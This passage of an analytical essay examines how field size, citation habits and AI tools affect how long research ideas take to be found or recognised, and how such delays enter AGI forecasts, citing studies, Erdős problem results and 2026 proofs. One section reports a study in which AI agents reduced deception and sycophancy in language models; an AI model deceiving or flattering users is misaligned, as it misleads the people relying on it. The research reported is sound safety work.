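The conference data allow a rough check. About 19% of papers in 2025 had language models among their keywords, but the number of papers without them still grew, from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Some older topics stopped growing. At ACL, the main language-processing conference, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022. But reinforcement learning kept growing steadily, and the number of researchers outside the most fashionable topic has generally grown.

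That is reassuring only if the missing idea is on a different topic from current work. Keyword counts may show many topics in a field where everyone uses the same method. A paper on medical images and a paper on chatbots have different keywords, but both probably describe neural networks trained by backpropagation. If AI turns out to need a method that replaces backpropagation, the 95% in the example could be realistic, or even too low.

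### Studies of narrowing in AI research

Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI research was becoming narrower, using 1.84 million papers from many fields, posted online by August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used software to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics, how different the topics were, and a combination of the two.

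The diversity of topics in AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though 60% of all the AI papers dated from after 2018. Papers with company authors covered a less diverse range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), particularly methods that need a lot of data and computing power. This focus affects what extra money can buy, since in 2021 American government agencies outside defence allocated only $1.5 billion to AI, less than 0.5% of what companies spent worldwide.

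Zhou and colleagues sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured how unequal the topics were in size with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Inequality fell until about 2012, the year of AlexNet, and then rose. They suggest that deep learning may have overshadowed other subjects. Their data end before the surge in papers on language models, so the concentration may have increased since then.

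Both studies measure shares of the field, which can mislead readers about how many people are looking for an idea. If diversity stays constant while a field triples in size, a typical small topic also triples in size. Inequality can rise even while every topic grows, as long as the largest topics grow fastest.

Measures of diversity can also pick up changes unrelated to ideas. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become much more alike after 2022. Much of that change came from more similar formatting and disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. The researchers still describe computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI.

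Large salaries may move researchers towards more conventional work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that young, highly cited scientists at leading institutions are the most likely to leave for industry, and that their papers tend to be less novel and less influential afterwards. However, this evidence covers only published work, and companies have good reason to keep their most original work secret, so the researchers' ideas may not have become more conventional.

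### Whether AI researchers forget old work

A field can also overlook ideas it already has. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of 71,500 NLP papers from 1990 to 2021, calls the tendency to cite mostly recent work "citational amnesia." It found that many of the most cited papers of the past decade drew their references from a very narrow range of years, and suggests that these papers may have encouraged others to do the same.

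In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of the work that NLP papers cited fell from 10.9 years to 6.2, and in computer vision it fell from 9.5 to 5.9. In one branch of particle physics it rose from 10.3 to 13.7. The share of references in NLP papers that were at least ten years old fell from 14% to below 4%.

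Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to the speed of AI research rather than to a bias against old work. A simple calculation supports this explanation. The output of the five conferences grew about 30% a year between 2017 and 2025. If a literature had always grown at that rate, and researchers chose references from it at random, the average cited paper would be a little under four years old. The work AI researchers cite is older than that on average, partly because they also draw on slower-growing subjects such as statistics.

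Old papers can get more attention even as their share of references falls. The number of NLP papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold over the same years. If reference lists stayed the same length and 4% of references were still to old work, the number of those references rose about ninefold. But researchers may have been citing the same few classics rather than forgotten papers.

The effect is easier to see in narrower subjects. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and an evaluation metric scores the answers of a finished system. These jobs are similar enough that research on one should help with the other. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that the papers cited in 2025 work on reward models were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years in work on metrics. About 62% of the references in the reward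 model work were to papers less than two years old. The paper presents this as further evidence that researchers are overlooking what others learned about judging text before language models became popular.

Industry-funded research shows the same tendency. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the typical age of references in industry-funded papers fell between 2018 and 2022 and came to vary less from paper to paper.

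This trend is not inevitable, since computer science as a whole once moved in the opposite direction. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) mentions that citations of papers more than ten years old rose 39% between 1990 and 2013. Scientists were then moving from library shelves to online search, which made old papers easier to find.

### Attention in large fields

The most direct study of how size affects a field is *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which covers 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations between them. Chu and Evans argue that too many papers can make it harder for a new idea to succeed. Readers who can't keep up judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors stay close to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly,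 one can sometimes start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

Citation patterns matched their predictions. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The list of the top 50 papers also became more stable as fields grew. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's rose from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

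Among papers published in 1980 that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% of their field, the typical paper took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. Researchers in large fields seem to recognise a new paper almost immediately or not at all. The transformer and the recent surges in AI topics fit this pattern. The slow accumulation of readers that eventually brought recognition to many sleeping beauties seems to be rarer in large fields.

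Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, which is high for a paper that has largely replaced the work it built on. They report the share of papers that count as disruptive. Multiplying this by the number of papers gives a less gloomy picture:

| Papers a year in the field | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Implied number of such papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
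| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the disruption index is a good measure of breakthroughs, larger fields produce more of them, but the number grows much more slowly than the field.

These are correlations, and field size may not be the cause. In a supplement, Chu and Evans describe an alternative in which a young field tries many directions until it finds a productive one, which then attracts both the citations and the new researchers. They found that size still mattered after they allowed for the passage of time, and that even experienced scientists cited the best-known papers more as their fields grew. These findings make size a plausible cause but don't rule out the alternative.

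AI does not fit easily with the idea that large fields get stuck. It was already one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, yet its researchers have since reorganised much of their work around language models. Evidently, a very large field can change direction when a new method produces strong enough results.

### The dispute over disruptive research

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the disruption index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The finding spread widely. If it is right, the share of work that breaks with the past has fallen over decades in which science grew.

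Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that missing references had distorted the scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references, so the formula gives the paper the highest possible score, 1, as soon as anyone cites it. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the study's charts, although they were still in its averages. In the database Holst and colleagues used for their replication, nearly all such papers had no recorded references. They checked 100 of these papers by hand and found that 93 had references the database had missed. Such errors are more common for old papers, so better record-keeping looks like a decline in disruption. Without the scores of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers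 and shrank substantially for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that a decline remains even without these papers. Using their critics' preferred data, they found that the average paper fell by about 15.5 percentile points in disruptiveness between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their own data, the index fell by 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also criticised the critics' database, which has nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, about a fifth of the entries in the critics' database are editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other non-research items.

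*Nature* published both sides' arguments on 12 August 2026. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, says almost all of the decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD says the decline is still large. The published critique has a milder title than the 2024 version and claims only that errors "can partially drive" the decline.

The two sides disagree less than their press releases suggest. In the original study, the average score in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. An overall fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of that, so Park and colleagues are right that some decline remains, though the critics are right that most of the original decline was probably an error.

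The remaining decline in disruption scores may still not reflect a change in science. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points to the growth in citations over time. As reference lists get longer, a later paper becomes more likely to cite both a work and at least one of its sources, which lowers the work's score even if it is just as original. The paper also reports that other researchers restored missing patent citations and found disruption rising in several fields related to information technology. Chu and Evans's table uses the same index, so its figures are uncertain too, but their results on the most-cited papers don't depend on the index.

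For forecasting, the number of breakthroughs matters more than how disruptive the average paper is. Park and his co-authors originally found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant while the literature grew enormously. If that holds after the corrections, adding researchers has done little to bring breakthroughs sooner. But the count depends on the highest disruption scores, where the database errors were worst.

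### Whether the remaining ideas are harder

More seekers will not shorten the wait if each has a smaller chance of success. The best-known evidence that this happens is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some technology, or of a whole economy, by the number of researchers working on it:

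research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up that pace required more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

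AI seems to follow the same pattern. The number of conference papers in the field rose eightfold in eight years, but even if the computation needed for a fixed level of performance now falls sixfold a year instead of threefold, progress is only about 1.6 times as fast as before (the ratio of the logarithms of 6 and 3).

This evidence is about steady streams of improvements, so it can't show how hard any particular missing idea is to find. But it does suggest correcting the calculation at the start of this section. If eight times as many teams each have a quarter of the former chance, the discovery rate doubles instead of rising eightfold, and a mean wait of 50 years falls to 25 instead of about six.

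### Which delays a larger field shortens

A larger field helps most with widely recognized problems. Clancy found that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be important, and a growing field puts more people to work on those problems. Continual learning probably has many times as many people working on it in 2026 as in 2016. If several approaches could solve it, the near-ties in machine learning are a better guide to the wait than the figures for ordinary research projects. The main danger is that all the teams make the same mistake.

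Money matters more than the number of researchers when a method needs more computing power than researchers can currently afford, because rising budgets can take years off the wait. More researchers help less directly, by making it more likely that someone remembers to retry the method when it becomes affordable.

For unfashionable ideas, growth in a field may shorten the discovery delay but lengthen the recognition delay. Suppose a field grows tenfold while an unpopular approach falls from 5% of its researchers to 1%. The approach then has twice as many people, who should make discoveries sooner if they have the equipment they need. But each of their papers competes with ten times as many others, and most readers have less reason to look at it. Late recognition is already common for this kind of work. In physics, Tao and colleagues found that papers whose reference lists departed throughout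 from the usual combinations of sources were the most likely to have delayed recognition and also had the greatest eventual impact.

A large field produces more data, which could help someone notice a neglected topic early. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict surges from four features of a topic's publication record, setting their thresholds with data from 2017 to 2021. Of the topics their method flagged, 27% surged between 2023 and 2025, twice the rate for all topics, and the method caught 63% of the surges. For 2026 to 2028, it flags reasoning, AI agents, models that handle both text and images, systems that look up documents before answering, and models that predict how the world will change. Large AI companies were already working on all of these when the researchers made the list.

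## Whether AI systems find missing and forgotten ideas faster

AI systems now search the literature, which could shorten recognition delays, and work on open problems, which could shorten discovery delays. They have so far been much less help to researchers deciding which untested ideas deserve an expensive trial.

### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to tell which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in 2023 he began listing them on a website. "Open" on this list means little more than that someone searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

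In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem that was considered open, and it referred him to a paper with the solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems." Olson (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only retrieved existing answers, and Weil deleted his post.

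The corrected story is still relevant to recognition delays. Over the following months, AI tools helped mark about 100 of the list's problems as solved, mostly by finding earlier work. Dozens of solutions had therefore been in print while the people most interested in them thought none existed.

A citation index like Garfield's leads a reader from one known paper to others. A language model can start from a description of the problem and find an answer written in different terms or another language. That would have helped with backpropagation, which Linnainmaa described in Finnish and Werbos in a dissertation whose title did not mention neural networks. Widrow's group knew exactly what it lacked, so a model trained on the control engineers' papers of the early 1960s might have helped the group find the method years before Werbos.

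This kind of search works only if someone asks the question. Bloom's list contains more than a thousand precise questions, but no biologist in 1930 would have asked a model how bacteria exchange genes.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model produced a solution itself or reproduced one from its training data. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons to be careful with announced solutions to Erdős problems. Companies also seldom disclose their failures, costs or how much mathematicians helped. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of attempts from early 2026 put the success rate at only 1–2%.

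### How long conjectures waited before AI

Mathematics is a good place to measure discovery delays, because we can count the years between the publication of a conjecture (a statement that seems true but lacks a proof) and its proof. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu et al., 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960. The first four took 60, 78, 8 and 24 years. Like averages for sleeping beauties, averages from such a list are too short, because they leave out conjectures that nobody has proved yet.

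*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) includes unproved conjectures as well as proved ones. Its data were consistent with a constant discovery rate of 1% a year, which implies a mean wait of 100 years. Hisano and Sornette did not trust this figure much, because they had few conjectures and the number of mathematicians had grown enormously over the period. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, fitted the same constant-rate model to another set of notable conjectures and estimated a half-life of about 117 years, or a mean wait of about 169 years.

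These estimates give a baseline for the events of 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them. If each of the other six had a 1% chance of a solution in a given year, the chance of two or more solutions in the same year would be

1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0015

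or about one in 700. Two of them fell in 2026, the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Even if the discovery rate had risen to 5% a year, the chance would have been only about 3%. Choosing which event to calculate after seeing it makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the historical rate clearly no longer applies to problems of this kind.

### The results of 2026

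Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes six months of results that began in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture was Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a question he posed in 1946. In October, a month after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives 377 and reports that most came from a single prompt.

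Riemann made his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

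The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked the reasoning.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

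These successes don't mean that every well-posed problem will soon be solved. At about the time of the Navier–Stokes proof, Epoch AI reported that 652 of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site remained unsolved. OpenAI's October release suggests that models succeed much more often than in early 2026, when their success rate was 1–2%, but we can't calculate a new rate without knowing how many problems the model attempted.

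### Neglected ideas, new ideas and known methods

A model could have solved these problems by combining published results or by inventing something mathematicians lacked. The difference matters to forecasters because progress in AI may depend on either kind of idea.

The Navier–Stokes proof used a method much like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. Their method was recent and several people were using it, so the proof is not an example of a model finding a neglected idea.

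The Riemann proof is harder to classify. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres, who cites an article by Konstantin Kakaes in Quanta Magazine. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated, and Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection.

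Mathematicians don't yet know how much of the argument is new. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, and Alpöge released only the code. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates and one main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over the powers of primes. The two estimates follow from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements but does not prove any of them outright, so any major new idea in the proof is probably there.

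Other cases also suggest that models mostly build on existing work. In August 2026 someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it extended other mathematicians' ideas to produce a new result on a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the request. The clearest case of an independent approach is a smaller result, GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to an Erdős problem in number theory. According to The Decoder, Tao judged it "rather different" from earlier proofs.

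Combining known results could still produce a conceptual advance in AI. LeCun's 1989 network combined Fukushima's design with backpropagation, and the variational autoencoder relied on theorems from 1958 and 1964. In both cases, the parts had been published years before anyone combined them. An AI system that could draw on the whole literature and try many combinations might have shortened these delays.

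AI research lacks the fast verification that mathematics has. The proof checker Lean can check within minutes or hours whether a step is valid, so a model can discard thousands of bad ideas quickly. No one could have confirmed in 1989 that convolutional networks would recognise ordinary photographs, because the test needed seven million times as much computation as LeCun's network had used.

### AI systems as AI researchers

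Some problems in AI research do come with a quick test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured each one. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, and revised them to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less capable.

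For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for methods from experienced human researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had practised on, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the test. But Anthropic attributes the 85% to repeated testing, so it may reflect the number of attempts as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

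In an earlier study by Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. After 800 hours of combined work, their best method recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct labels. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work, so a company can afford many such attempts.

Both studies measured progress towards a target that people had chosen and could score. They are good evidence that AI shortens the wait for such improvements, but much weaker evidence that it does the same for missing ideas whose value would not show up on an existing benchmark.

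The best evidence on AI research as a whole comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

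| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

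Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster research must be going to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which has not sped up, so new methods must account for all of the acceleration. If c is the old yearly contribution from computing power and m the old contribution from better methods, methods must now contribute 2(c + m) − c, which is

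2 + c/m

times as much as before. Using the logarithms of the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues cite, fourfold a year for computation and sixfold for efficiency, this comes to about 2.8. Cotra's own range is roughly 2 to 3.

New methods also require experiments, and computing power limits how many can be run. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of each. Developing methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power then requires four to nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

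Suppose a missing idea has a discovery rate of 2% a year, which gives a mean wait of 50 years. If AI raises the rate by a factor of 2.8, the mean wait falls to about 18 years, and if it raises the rate tenfold, to five. The smaller factor better suits an idea that needs large experiments, and the larger one an idea that mostly needs thought. Neither applies if the AI systems are working on something else. METR measured a stream of benchmark improvements, which could double in speed without bringing any particular breakthrough closer.

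### Judging which ideas are promising

When testing ideas is expensive, someone has to choose which ones to test. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well language models make this choice for AI safety research. They used a model to write research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher had confidently scored one at least two points above the other.

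The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time. Other researchers' scores matched that choice 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 50%, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. All the other models' results were consistent with chance.

Some of the failure may be easy to correct. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals prompted by the same question. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

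Human judgement was not very reliable either. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals matched only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 77% only after discussion and after Baig and colleagues dropped uncertain judgements and close calls.

A model that agreed perfectly with experts would also repeat their mistakes. Hinton told Rumelhart that backpropagation would not work, and Werbos's committee had doubted it too. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) instead judged papers by how quickly they gathered citations, and found that leading models predicted this badly. They suspected that the measure was flawed, and it certainly is for this purpose, because it would count every sleeping beauty as a bad idea.

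A better standard is whether an idea worked. In a 2025 study that Baig and colleagues cite, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave models pairs of competing AI research ideas and asked which had done better in published experiments. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A specially trained model that could look up papers chose correctly 64% of the time on language-processing ideas, compared with 49% for human experts. So training can improve this kind of judgement, at least when the ideas aim at the same benchmark.

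Poor judgement matters less if agents can try everything. Retesting 1,000 neglected papers would cost an AI company $220,000 if each paper took an agent ten hours at $22 an hour. Such a programme would have shown that backpropagation worked, because a 1960s computer could have run the 1986 demonstrations in minutes or hours. It could also settle whether Sutton's proposed solution to catastrophic forgetting works, at least on a small scale.

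Small tests would not have shown the value of several of the other delayed ideas. The first diffusion models made poor images, LSTMs needed further inventions before they were useful, and convolutional networks needed far more computing power. An agent that ran a small test of any of these and moved on would have made the same mistake as the human researchers. Someone still has to recognise which disappointing results deserve more work, and the evidence that models can do that is weak.

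### Whether models keep having the same ideas

The earlier formula for the discovery rate, λ = n × p, counts only teams that search independently. Thousands of copies of one model share the same parameters and training, so they may keep proposing the same ideas.

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, then removed near-duplicates. Only about 200 ideas per topic were left. If that rate were typical, 4,000 generated ideas would be worth about as much as 200 independent ones. Expert reviewers still rated the selected AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers, so the individual ideas were not necessarily conventional.

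That model is now very old, but developers still take precautions against repetition. To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues ran their generator 20 times for each question, showed it different paper summaries on different runs, and filtered the results for diversity. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to give agents different reading and instructions. Their ideas should then be less alike.

The near-ties of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI systems search in the same places. The two encryption proofs posted three hours apart came from the same OpenAI model. But OpenAI's solution to the Euler problem was very different from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which was also found with the help of AI. Models from different companies, or guided by different people, may therefore search more widely than copies of one model. Human researchers also tend to pursue the same approaches, so AI systems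 should be compared with them rather than with perfectly independent searchers.

If models repeat one another, waiting times estimated from duplicate discoveries will become misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems make 80% of a field's discoveries and that half of these are duplicated within a year. People make the other 20%, and only 2% of their discoveries are duplicated that quickly. Overall, about 40% of discoveries are duplicated within a year, which by the earlier formula implies a mean rediscovery wait of about two years. For the ideas that only people find, the mean wait would still be about 50 years.

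## How uncertain breakthroughs enter an AI forecast

Finding a missing idea could take about three months if many machine learning teams are looking for it, or 50 years or more if hardly anyone is. To estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster also has to decide how many ideas are missing and how much to change the forecast each year that none is found. Forecasters have tried counting past ideas, counting years of failure, and treating research as a smooth process that can speed up or slow down.

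### Counting past insights

In 2018 the Median Group released an interactive model that estimates when AGI will arrive from the number of insights it requires. According to Epoch AI, the group listed past discoveries that it judged at least as significant as LSTM, and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, or assigns a probability to each possible share. The model then extends the line to estimate when the total will reach the number required.

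If insights have arrived at an even pace for T years, and people have found a share f of them, then

remaining wait = T × (1 − f) / f

From 1945 to 2026, T is 81 years.

| Share already found | Remaining wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81 years |
| 80% | 20 years |
| 90% | 9 years |
| 95% | 4 years |

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the guess, and nobody has a good way to choose between 80% and 95%. Users who preferred not to guess could apply a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve that allows the total to be many times the number found so far.

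In a review of forecasts from around the end of 2022, Epoch AI listed the insights model's probability of AGI, or of AI with a comparable effect on the world, as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The median date was after 3000. Eight staff members weighted five models by how much they trusted them. The insights model received an average weight of 0.03, and two of the eight gave it zero. Half of the total weight went to an earlier model by Cotra, which estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparison with the human brain and gave a 47% chance by 2050.

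The model's obvious weakness is its straight line, which is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first and too pessimistic if discovery speeds up as the field grows. The recent end of the line is also likely to be too low, because insights can take years to be recognized. Anyone compiling the list in 2018 would probably have left out diffusion models, which had drawn little notice since appearing in 2015. But the model requires users to state how much they think is missing, which most forecasts leave vague.

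### Treating each year as a failed attempt

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated when AGI will arrive without guessing what is still missing. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI. He then asked what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive.

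The classic way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. After n attempts with no success, it puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, 65 years without AGI give a chance of 1/67, or about 1.5%, for the next year. But the rule gives implausibly high estimates when a field is new. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that it would have put the chance of AGI at 50% in the field's first year and 91% within the first ten.

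Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/X, chosen by looking at other cases. In the simplest version, each failed year adds one to the denominator:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 / (X + n)

If the yearly chance of a breakthrough starts at 1 in 100, it falls to 1 in 200 after a century without one. A forecaster who is more confident in the starting figure can make the chance fall more slowly, for example to 1 in 110 over the same century.

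To choose X, Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that scientists were deliberately trying to build, at inventions that had transformed work, and at famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central figure. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives a short formula for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036:

16 / (299 + 65 + 16) = 4.2%

He then counted attempts by effort instead of by year. In one version, each 1% rise in the total work done by AI researchers was an attempt. In the other, each 1% rise in the computation used for the largest system was an attempt. A year of fast growth therefore includes many attempts. For example, a fourfold increase in computation counts as ln 4 / ln 1.01, or about 139 attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computation.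 His overall estimate, which included some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

Davidson found that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it is far away. A forecaster could put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% only if they had believed from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

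The method's major drawback is that it ignores what AI systems can do. At the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a 10/380, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. That chance has fallen because six of the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 have passed without AGI, even though AI improved greatly in that time.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies a similar method to the missing idea instead of to AGI. It uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that an equally important idea will arrive within nine more years. The chance that it arrives within t years is t/(9 + t), which is Davidson's formula without the 299. For three years, that is 25%. For an idea as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five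 years and 50% after 16.

The post uses these figures to argue against people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The argument seems right, since even a sceptic should allow for an early arrival. The precise numbers are less reliable, because they depend on which past event is chosen as the starting point. The same post lists the reasoning models of 2024 as a landmark, and starting from those would give a median of two years. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* warns that rules of this kind do especially badly when people have been watching for only a short time but have good reason to expect a long wait.

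### Research progress in the AI Futures model

The best-known current model, which AI Futures released in December 2025, forecasts AI progress in three stages without listing the ideas that are still missing. The first stage extrapolates METR's measure of the longest programming tasks that models can complete, judged by how long people need for them, to estimate when AI will do all of an AI company's coding. The second estimates when AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third estimates how fast AI improves once it does all the research.

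Ideas enter as a rate of improvement. Coding work, research taste and computing power for experiments together produce better methods, and each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. What happens after full automation depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months, and each later doubling takes b times as long as the previous one. If b is 0.7, all the doublings together, including the first, fit into a limited time:

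6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months

If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress would explode until it met some physical limit. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so improvements in taste alone would not cause an explosion. In the model's median case b is 1.2, but 38% of its simulations have b below 1. These figures count only improvements in taste, and growth in computing power would make progress somewhat faster.

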